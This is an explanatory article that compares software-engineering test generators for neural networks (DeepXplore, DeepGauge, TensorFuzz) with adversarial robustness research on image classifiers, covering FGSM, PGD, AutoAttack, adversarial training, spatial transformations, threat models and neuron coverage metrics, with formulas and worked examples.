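# Test generation for neural networks compared with adversarial robustness research

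## Two fields that look for inputs a neural network gets wrong

Test generation for neural networks is a branch of software engineering research. Its tools take a trained network and produce new inputs on which the network's output is wrong. Adversarial robustness researchers, who work in machine learning and computer security, also construct inputs that a network misclassifies, by slightly altering existing ones, and they try to train networks that withstand such alterations. Robustness research in this sense began in 2013, and testing research began in 2017. Both fields have worked mostly on image classifiers, so conclusions about other kinds of network would need separate evidence.

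### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. In a neural network, layers of simple units called neurons compute these scores. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights using examples with known labels.

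The loss, written $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong the output is for a network with weights $\theta$, a picture $x$ and the correct label $y$. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. During training, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight increases. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

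Attackers use the same gradient calculation as training, but they hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Anyone who has the weights can compute it with one forward and one backward pass through the network, then use it to choose how to change the pixels when searching for an image the network gets wrong.

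### Adversarial examples and three attacks

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier labels $x + r$ as $l$ while all pixel values stay within their legal range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. The method worked on every network and every picture they tried. Changes that a person can hardly see made AlexNet, a photograph classifier, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich".

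Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Between 2% and 87% of the adversarial examples made for one small network also caused errors in another, depending on the pair.

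Testers call the original, correctly labelled picture the seed, a term that also suits attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. For a seed $x$, a distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, an adversarial example is any legal picture $z$ with $d(x, z) \le \varepsilon$ that the classifier does not give the seed's label. The most popular distances are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any pixel, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean distance. Changes under such a limit are called norm-bounded. A full threat model also includes the attacker's goal and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

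**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to move every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues expected one crude step to suffice because small changes to many pixels add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, pushing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the score rises by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. With $\varepsilon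 = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A larger $\varepsilon$ raises the success rate but makes the change easier to see, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. FGSM is fast but imprecise, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was never meant to find the smallest change that works.

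**PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each one it projects the picture back into the allowed set, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the seed. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection, the update is

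$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The search usually starts at a random point in the allowed set and can be restarted from others. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

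In practice, PGD's success depends on its settings. Croce and Hein traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack stalls, even if the network misclassifies similar pictures. On one published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, dividing all scores by a constant restored the gradient. This doesn't change any predictions, but it gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

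Croce and Hein's remedy is **AutoAttack**, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The others are FAB, another white-box attack, and Square Attack, a black-box attack limited to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack. In all but two cases it was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become a common way to evaluate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 models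 there.

### Adversarial training

The standard repair in robustness research puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pictures and labels, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$, so the allowed set consists of the pictures $x + \delta$. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's task. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst loss small. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, replaces the original pictures with the results, and takes an ordinary training step. That step changes the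 weights, so the program has to run PGD again for the next batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM examples, giving equal weight to clean and altered pictures. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified between 86% and 90% of FGSM examples, so the improvement came from searching for the worst case rather than from more varied training data. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to generate the training examples and reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

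No permitted change could cause an error if the inner maximum, the highest loss any permitted change can produce, were small for every picture. PGD can't establish this because it may miss the worst change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower the measurement, as AutoAttack did for dozens of models.

### The vocabulary of software testing

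Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The rule for deciding whether an output is wrong is called the oracle. Because nobody can try every input, testers also measure coverage, which is how much of the program their inputs have exercised. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the common definitions, in which statement coverage records whether each instruction has run and branch coverage records whether the program has followed each possible outcome of every "if". It also reports that a European space standard requires 100% statement coverage for software at its two critical levels.

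*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why testers measure code coverage. A program has a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. Random inputs will almost never trigger it, but a coverage report will at least show that some of the code has never run.

Fuzzing automates the search for inputs that make a program fail. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop for ordinary software. The fuzzer picks a seed input from a pool, changes it at random, runs the program on the results and reports any crash. If a changed input reaches new code without crashing the program, the fuzzer adds it to the pool to change again later. This last step makes coverage-guided fuzzing effective, because the fuzzer can reach a bug that lies behind several conditions by satisfying them one at a time.

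Code coverage and crash detection work poorly for testing neural networks. A network performs the same matrix multiplications whatever the picture, so the same lines of code run each time. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input gave 100% code coverage for most of the systems they tested. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. A network that mistakes a truck for the sky still returns a label without crashing, and a newly generated picture has no recorded correct label to compare that label with.

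Testers had met this oracle problem before and had two ways around it. One is the metamorphic relation, a known link between inputs that implies a link between outputs. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, illustrates it with the sine function. Since $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, a program that returns different values for $x$ and $\pi - x$ has a bug, and a tester can tell this without knowing the correct value. For neural networks, the typical relation requires the output to stay the same. For example, a car should steer in much the same way when the light changes. The definition of an adversarial example relies on this kind of relation, because it assumes that a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ leaves the true label unchanged.

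Differential testing runs several programs with the same purpose on one input and flags disagreement. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share, because these produce no disagreement.

### Test generators from 2017 onwards

*DeepXplore*, which Pei and colleagues presented at an operating systems conference in October 2017, combined neuron coverage with differential testing. It used gradients with respect to the input, as adversarial attacks do, and found thousands of disagreements among 15 networks trained on five datasets. *DeepTest* (Tian et al., 2017), which shares two authors with *DeepXplore*, tested steering networks for cars. It applied nine transformations, such as rotation, blur, fog and rain, to road images and used metamorphic relations as the oracle.

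DeepGauge followed in March 2018 with finer measures of coverage, which Ma and colleagues tested on inputs from FGSM and three other attacks. Two fuzzers came later that year. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), in July, counted an input as new coverage if it produced internal activations far from any seen before. DeepHunter, in September, built its fuzzing loop around image transformations meant to preserve the picture's meaning. Its peer-reviewed version dates from 2019, according to the reference list of *NPC* (2022), a later paper on coverage. More recently, *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reviews many successors, and *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds another fuzzer.

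By 2017, robustness research had a definition of failure, fast ways to find failures and a method of repair. Some testers explicitly adopted that definition. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses "bugs" to mean adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues objected that adversarial inputs are limited to tiny, invisible changes unless someone checks them by hand, and that they exercise only part of a network's logic. Inputs from their tool, DeepXplore, achieved 33.2% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of adversarial inputs. That difference matters only if higher neuron coverage exposes failures that attacks miss.

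Goodfellow, who had co-written the FGSM paper, also co-wrote TensorFuzz, which tests networks for more than wrong labels. One of its targets was a digit classifier with a deliberately faulty loss computation. No MNIST image triggered a numerical error in it, but the fuzzer quickly found inputs that did. Any tester would call such an error a failure, but it falls outside the definition of an adversarial example, which covers only wrong labels.

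Most test generators look for inputs that make a network produce a wrong label or steering angle. They start from a seed input, search a set of allowed inputs, and stop when an oracle flags the output as wrong. Adversarial attacks work the same way. Test generators differ in their allowed sets, ways of guiding the search, and oracles. It is an open question whether these differences lead to failures and repairs that robustness research did not already have, or whether testing research has repeated the same search under other names.

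## Which changes to an input are allowed

Take a classifier $f$, a seed $x$ with correct label $y$, and an allowed set $S(x)$, which contains every changed version of the seed that a method may produce. Adversarial attacks and most test generators then face the same problem:

$$\text{find } x' \in S(x) \text{ such that } f(x') \neq y$$

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this condition to define an untargeted adversarial example, where any wrong label counts. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label $y^*$, so the condition is $f(x') = y^*$. The search is a norm-bounded attack if $S(x)$ contains all pictures within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed, and a metamorphic test if $S(x)$ contains rotated, darkened or foggy copies of the seed.

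Given this overlap, a robustness researcher could describe test generation as adversarial search under a weaker threat model. This description is only partly correct. Test generators mostly solve the same problem as attacks, but whether they allow a smaller set of changes, and whether they search that set less well, depend on the kind of change. If they always solved the same problem with a smaller set and a weaker search, a network that survived a strong attack should also survive the test generators, and testing research would have little to add.

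### Whether testers and attackers solve the same problem

In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues describe five tools from the group behind DeepXplore. Each tool checks whether a network gives a transformed picture the same label as the original. If the network labelled the original correctly and the transformation doesn't change the true label, any change in the network's label solves the problem above.

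Researchers who classify these tools disagree on where to draw the line between test generation and adversarial attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* has separate chapters on testing and on adversarial attacks. VeriVis, one of the five tools, checks a network on every distinct version of an image that a transformation can produce. It was introduced as a verification tool, but the survey puts it in the chapter on attacks, next to work on rotation and translation. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) lists AdvGAN among the test generators, although it trains a network with an adversarial loss to produce failing inputs in a single pass. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* uses the number of adversarial examples among its generated tests as part of the evidence for their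 quality.

Differential testing is the main exception, because it doesn't use the correct label. DeepXplore starts from unlabelled seeds and requires only that all the networks under test give a seed the same label $c$. It then looks for a changed version of the seed on which they disagree. If $c$ was correct, the changed picture is an adversarial example for the network that no longer outputs $c$. But if $c$ was wrong, that network's new label may be correct.

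Differential testing misses mistakes that all the networks share, which an attack on one network would count. Pei and colleagues thought this rarely matters, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others, which is some reason to doubt that. Even when all the networks are wrong, they may give different wrong labels, which DeepXplore would detect.

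### DeepXplore's objective, term by term

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of their five datasets. Three datasets contain pictures: MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs, and road images from Udacity's self-driving challenge. Of the other two, one contains PDF documents and the other Android apps, which the networks classify as harmless or malicious. For each run, they drew 2,000 seeds at random from the dataset's test set.

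For each seed, DeepXplore picks one network $j$ at random as the one to mislead. Write $F_k(x)[c]$ for the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$, and $f_n(x)$ for the output of a neuron $n$. DeepXplore changes the input to increase

$$\Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the user sets.

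The part with $F_j$ is an untargeted attack on network $j$, since increasing $-\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$ means lowering the probability of the label that $j$ currently gives. PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss, $-\log F_j(x)[c]$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log F_j(x)[c]\big) = -\frac{\nabla_x F_j(x)[c]}{F_j(x)[c]}$$

The denominator is a positive number, so it affects only the length of the gradient, and both methods change the pixels in the same direction. With only one network under test and $\lambda_2 = 0$, DeepXplore would be a gradient attack with an unusual set of allowed changes.

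The sum over the other networks steers the search toward inputs on which they keep their answer. An attacker doesn't need this term, but DeepXplore does because it uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. The term also steers the search away from failures that the networks share. Suppose that $\lambda_1 = 1$, the value Pei and colleagues used for pictures, and that some change lowers the probability of $c$ by 0.1 in all three networks. The sum falls by 0.2 and the attack term rises by 0.1, so the objective falls by 0.1 and DeepXplore moves in another direction, even though the change would help an attacker.

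The last term, $\lambda_2 f_n(x)$, raises the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. DeepXplore picks that neuron at random and, for images, gives the term a weight of only 0.1. This term is the only part of the objective that has no counterpart in a standard attack.

At each step, DeepXplore computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the input, alters that gradient to satisfy a constraint, and moves the input along the result. It stops working on a seed once network $j$ disagrees with the others. The constraint is what defines the allowed set, and Pei and colleagues used three for pictures:

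- Under the lighting constraint, every pixel changes by the same amount. The picture gets brighter if the average entry of the gradient is positive, and darker otherwise.
- For a blocked camera, only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change. DeepXplore can put the rectangle anywhere.
- For dirt on the lens, DeepXplore places several tiny patches, whose pixels may only get darker.

Under the lighting constraint, DeepXplore can choose only one number, the shift $b$ that it adds to every pixel, whereas an attack on an MNIST digit can change each of the 784 pixels separately. DeepXplore still uses gradient ascent to choose $b$. The derivative of the objective with respect to $b$ is the sum of the gradient's entries, which has the same sign as their average.

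Except for a few example images, all the image experiments used only the lighting constraint. With 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each ImageNet network, and between 827 and 1,968 for each digit network, so uniform changes in brightness can produce many failures. The counts don't show how large the changes were, because the constraint fixes the form of a change but not its total size.

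For malware, the constraints keep the file working. DeepXplore may add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file in which the app declares its permissions and components, but it may not delete entries or change the code. For PDFs, DeepXplore takes its restrictions from an earlier study of how to evade a malware detector, so the tester may make the same changes as the attacker.

### When one allowed set is weaker than another

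A linear classifier with 100 input pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, shows how restrictive the lighting constraint is. Its margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the best wrong one, so it makes a mistake when the margin is negative. Fifty pixels have a weight of +0.1 in the margin, and the other fifty have a weight of −0.08. The seed has a margin of 0.5, and its pixels lie between 0.6 and 0.9, so all the changes below keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

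Darkening every pixel by 0.1 lowers the margin by only 0.1. The pixels with positive weights lower it by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, but the pixels with negative weights raise it by 50 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.4. A norm-bounded attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can darken the first group and brighten the second, which lowers the margin by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

| Change | Margin afterwards | Within $\varepsilon = 0.1$? | Correct label? |
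|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Darken all pixels by 0.1 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Move each pixel by 0.1 in its worst direction | −0.4 | Yes | No |
| Darken all pixels by 0.6 | −0.1 | No | No |

Darkening by 0.5 would bring the margin to zero, and darkening further causes an error. In general, a uniform shift changes the margin by $|\sum_i w_i| / \sum_i |w_i|$ times as much as the best norm-bounded change of the same size, where the $w_i$ are the weights. Here the factor is 1/9. If all the weights had the same sign, it would be 1, and shifting all pixels together would be as effective as the best norm-bounded change. If the weights summed to zero, no change in brightness would cause an error.

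Testing is clearly weaker than an attack when the attacker's allowed set contains the tester's. Every failure available to the tester is then also available to the attacker, so a network with no failures in the larger set has none in the smaller. Norm-bounded changes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ include all uniform shifts of up to 0.1, but not all shifts of up to 0.6. With the larger shifts, neither method is weaker because neither set contains the other. The norm bound excludes the darker picture in the last row of the table, which is a failure the tester can use, and the lighting constraint excludes the attacker's failure.

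The attacker could restore the containment by raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.6, but then the definition of failure would no longer work. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the set includes a picture in which every pixel is the same mid-grey, and nobody could say that this still shows the seed's label. Large norm bounds therefore admit pictures that nobody should expect the network to get right, even though a large, uniform change in brightness can leave a picture readable.

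The same is largely true of changes that move or blur the content. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is, for most pictures, a large change in any of the usual norms. Where a white stroke meets a black background, a one-pixel shift can turn a white pixel black, the largest change possible for a pixel. Rotation has the same effect along edges, and blur replaces sharp edges with intermediate greys.

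Some test generators no longer work by changing pixels. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. A genetic algorithm mutates and selects those lists to find pictures on which two classifiers disagree. The allowed set is whatever the GAN can produce, which can't be called smaller than a norm-bounded set. With the same time budget, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier tool, DRfuzz, which the paper attributes to the larger space DiffGAN can explore.

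### Rotations and translations, where the two fields use the same set

Robustness researchers have also studied changes that are not norm-bounded. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) examines networks that misclassify rotated and shifted pictures. Mądry, whose group made PGD the standard attack, co-wrote the paper. It allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three numbers therefore describe every change: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

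Engstrom and colleagues searched this set in three ways. The gradient search ran 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, which works because the loss is differentiable with respect to the angle and the shifts. The random search tried 10 transformations and kept the worst. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 775 in total. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks under each search, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

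| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid, 775 tries | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random rotations and shifts beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 by more than 40 percentage points. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for individual pictures. The loss had many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST it also had wide flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. But with norm-bounded changes, PGD reaches similar losses wherever it starts and does far more damage than random noise.

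So whether testers search less well than attackers depends on the set of allowed changes. An attack that follows the gradient has a large advantage over random mutation when hundreds or thousands of pixels can move independently, but trying many combinations works better when there are only three numbers to choose. VeriVis tries every possibility. It can do this because pixel values and coordinates are whole numbers, so a picture with $n$ pixels has a finite number of distinct rotated versions. Pei and colleagues put the limit at $n^3$ in their overview of the five tools. A tester who has checked all these versions has searched the set as well as any attacker could.

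The same overview repeats the objection that adversarial research keeps to tiny changes, and adds that such research doesn't try to find as many failures as possible. Both criticisms are fair for FGSM but not for Engstrom and colleagues, who tried 775 visible transformations on each picture and counted how many caused errors. On MNIST, for about 10% of the digits the network had originally got right, at least a fifth of the transformations caused an error.

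Engstrom and colleagues' results also confirm that rotations and norm-bounded changes are separate problems. Under the grid search, an MNIST network adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 6.0% accuracy compared with 2.8%. Combining both kinds of change in one attack reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

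Testing researchers later adopted the same allowed set. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) cites Engstrom and colleagues for the limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels, and uses the same network design for one of its classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues count a seed as a failure if any transformation in the grid causes an error, whereas Zhong and colleagues sample transformations at random and call a seed weak if the share classified correctly falls below a threshold such as 75%.

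Suppose that exactly one of the 775 transformations of a picture causes an error. Engstrom and colleagues would count the picture as a failure, while Zhong and colleagues would call it robust because a random rotation almost never causes an error. An attacker who can choose the angle cares about the single failure, but someone who installs a camera slightly askew mostly cares about the share of transformations that cause errors. The two papers differ in how they summarise the set of transformations, not in which changes they allow.

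Zhong and colleagues used their measure to build two detectors that flag weak inputs while the network is running. One reads the network's internal features, and the other checks only how much the predicted labels vary across transformed copies of the input. Their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 91.4% and 99.1%. Unlike an attack, which produces failures for seeds whose labels are already known, these detectors can flag a new picture before anyone has labelled it.

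### What the attacker wants, knows and can try

A threat model covers the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as the changes allowed to an input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the computing effort an attack needs as a separate item. Gilmer and colleagues add the order in which the attacker and defender move. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender trains the network, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them.

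Two methods can allow the same changes to an input but differ in how they search among those changes and what access to the network they need. In the rotation experiments, the gradient search needed the network's weights, while the random search needed only the network's outputs for ten queries. The random search also worked better, so an attacker without access to the weights would have been at no disadvantage.

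Testers usually don't state an attacker's goal or budget, because they have no attacker in mind. Papers on test generators state whether a tool needs the network's weights, but they treat this as a property of the tool. DeepXplore reads the weights of every network under test, counts any disagreement between the networks as a success, and cycles through its seeds until it reaches a chosen level of neuron coverage. In attack terms, this is an untargeted white-box adversary with a large budget, and it assumes at least as much knowledge of the network as PGD does.

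White-box access makes sense for both fields. A developer testing her own network has the weights, and hiding them from the test generator would only make the test less thorough. Robustness researchers mostly assume a white-box attacker for a similar reason. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* explains that this assumption permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

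The missing budget becomes a problem when a test finds nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that researchers need a threat model even if they don't care about security, because without one, either no experiment could contradict their claims or a trivial one could. Likewise, a developer who reports after testing that her network "handles changes in lighting" has said little that anyone could check unless she adds how far the brightness could shift, which seeds she used and how long the search ran. Engstrom and colleagues give all of this for rotations, so anyone can repeat their search or try a finer grid.

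### Whether small norm bounds describe real attackers

Robustness researchers have often defined their attacker more precisely than testers have, but Gilmer and colleagues object that this attacker may not exist. Their objection applies to papers that present small norm-bounded changes as a security problem. They found much the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm, and wins if the classifier gets the changed picture wrong.

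Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such limits. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, from the most to the least restricted:

- A change that people can't distinguish from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need this and found no compelling example.
- A change that preserves the content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border.
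- Any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise that guards would take for an ordinary face.
- Any input with the required content. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run.
- Any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition.

The standard rules fit the first type best, but still poorly. Pictures at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously damaged. The usual motivating examples also don't require small changes. Many papers imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues argue that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also fall over by themselves, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

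They also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because all of them made some errors on unaltered pictures. Many of the defences increased the number of these errors, which made the attack easier.

A defence designed for a norm bound can give little protection against less restricted attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best defence under the standard rules at the time, which was designed for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps away from any bright pixel of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This needed no access to the weights or the training data, and the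 median number of queries before an error was 6. Without the attack framing, the line method could be described as a simple test generator.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of it in a separate subsection. His colleagues argue that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replies that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other networks. FGSM examples are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce one for most undefended networks by computing a single gradient. Developers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker to be present.

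The paper also gives a reason for norm bounds unrelated to security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because a small enough change keeps the seed's label and researchers don't have to label the test cases themselves. They hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions directly optimised the norm-bounded measure and didn't seem to carry over.

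A later defence of norm bounds, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), accepts much of the criticism, including that the norm-bounded threat model is too weak, since real attackers don't keep to small changes, and also too strong, since few attackers can set every pixel exactly. It still recommends work on norm bounds, partly because nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person", and partly because it considers robustness to norm-bounded changes the basis for robustness to other kinds of change.

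The point about formulas is sound and explains why norm bounds survived the criticism. The bedrock argument is harder to reconcile with the rotation experiments, in which adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ changes made an MNIST network worse. Norm-bounded robustness may still be necessary for a network to withstand every change a person would ignore, since those include very small pixel changes, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

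This debate gives testers some support, because the changes they favour, such as lighting, dirt on a lens and small rotations, mostly preserve the content of a picture. Gilmer and colleagues called that type of change largely unexplored in the robustness literature and urged researchers to study it. Nobody has a formula for it, so a tester has to choose each transformation and its limits by hand, and a passing result applies only to those choices.

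## Whether coverage leads the search to different failures

DeepXplore's objective has one term that no standard attack has. This term rewards changes that activate a neuron no earlier test has activated. Testing researchers hope this guidance will spread the search over everything a network does. *NPC*, the paper that introduced neuron path coverage, calls attacks ad hoc because they follow the gradient to specific adversarial examples and usually produce similar ones from the same seed. It argues that the errors found by testing are "expected to be more diverse" because testing explores more of the network's decision logic.

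If that is right, a developer who has already run a strong attack should still run a coverage-guided test, because it would find mistakes with other causes. *NPC* does not test this, since none of the experiments for its five research questions compares the failures from a coverage-guided search with those from an attack. Other researchers have come closer to making that comparison, and most of their findings count against the claim.

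### How to compute coverage

Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the set of test inputs and $f_n(x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. With a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : f_n(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

One of the finer measures in DeepGauge is k-multisection coverage. The tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest output of each neuron. She then divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections, $S_{n,1}$ to $S_{n,k}$, and computes the share of all sections that the tests have reached:

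$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \big|\{i : f_n(x) \in S_{n,i} \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}\big|}{k\,|N|}$$

A companion measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall above or below the training range. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.

This example uses a network with four neurons, A to D, whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 during training. The threshold is 0.5, and each neuron has four sections, for a total of 16. The last two columns give the coverage after each new input.

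| Input | A | B | C | D | Neuron coverage | 4-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/16 = 25% |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3/4 = 75% | 7/16 = 44% |
| $x_3$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3/4 = 75% | 10/16 = 63% |

The first input activates A and C, and the second adds B. The third activates only A and C, so neuron coverage stays at 75%. Multisection coverage still rises, because A, B and C each produce an output in a section that no earlier input reached.

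Suppose that all three pictures show cats, and that the network answers "cat" when A's output is higher than C's and "dog" otherwise. The network gets only $x_3$ wrong, yet $x_3$ adds nothing to neuron coverage. It adds three sections to multisection coverage, but so does $x_2$, which the network gets right. Neither formula contains a label, so coverage can lead a search to failures only if unusual activity and wrong answers tend to occur together, and researchers have to test by experiment whether they do.

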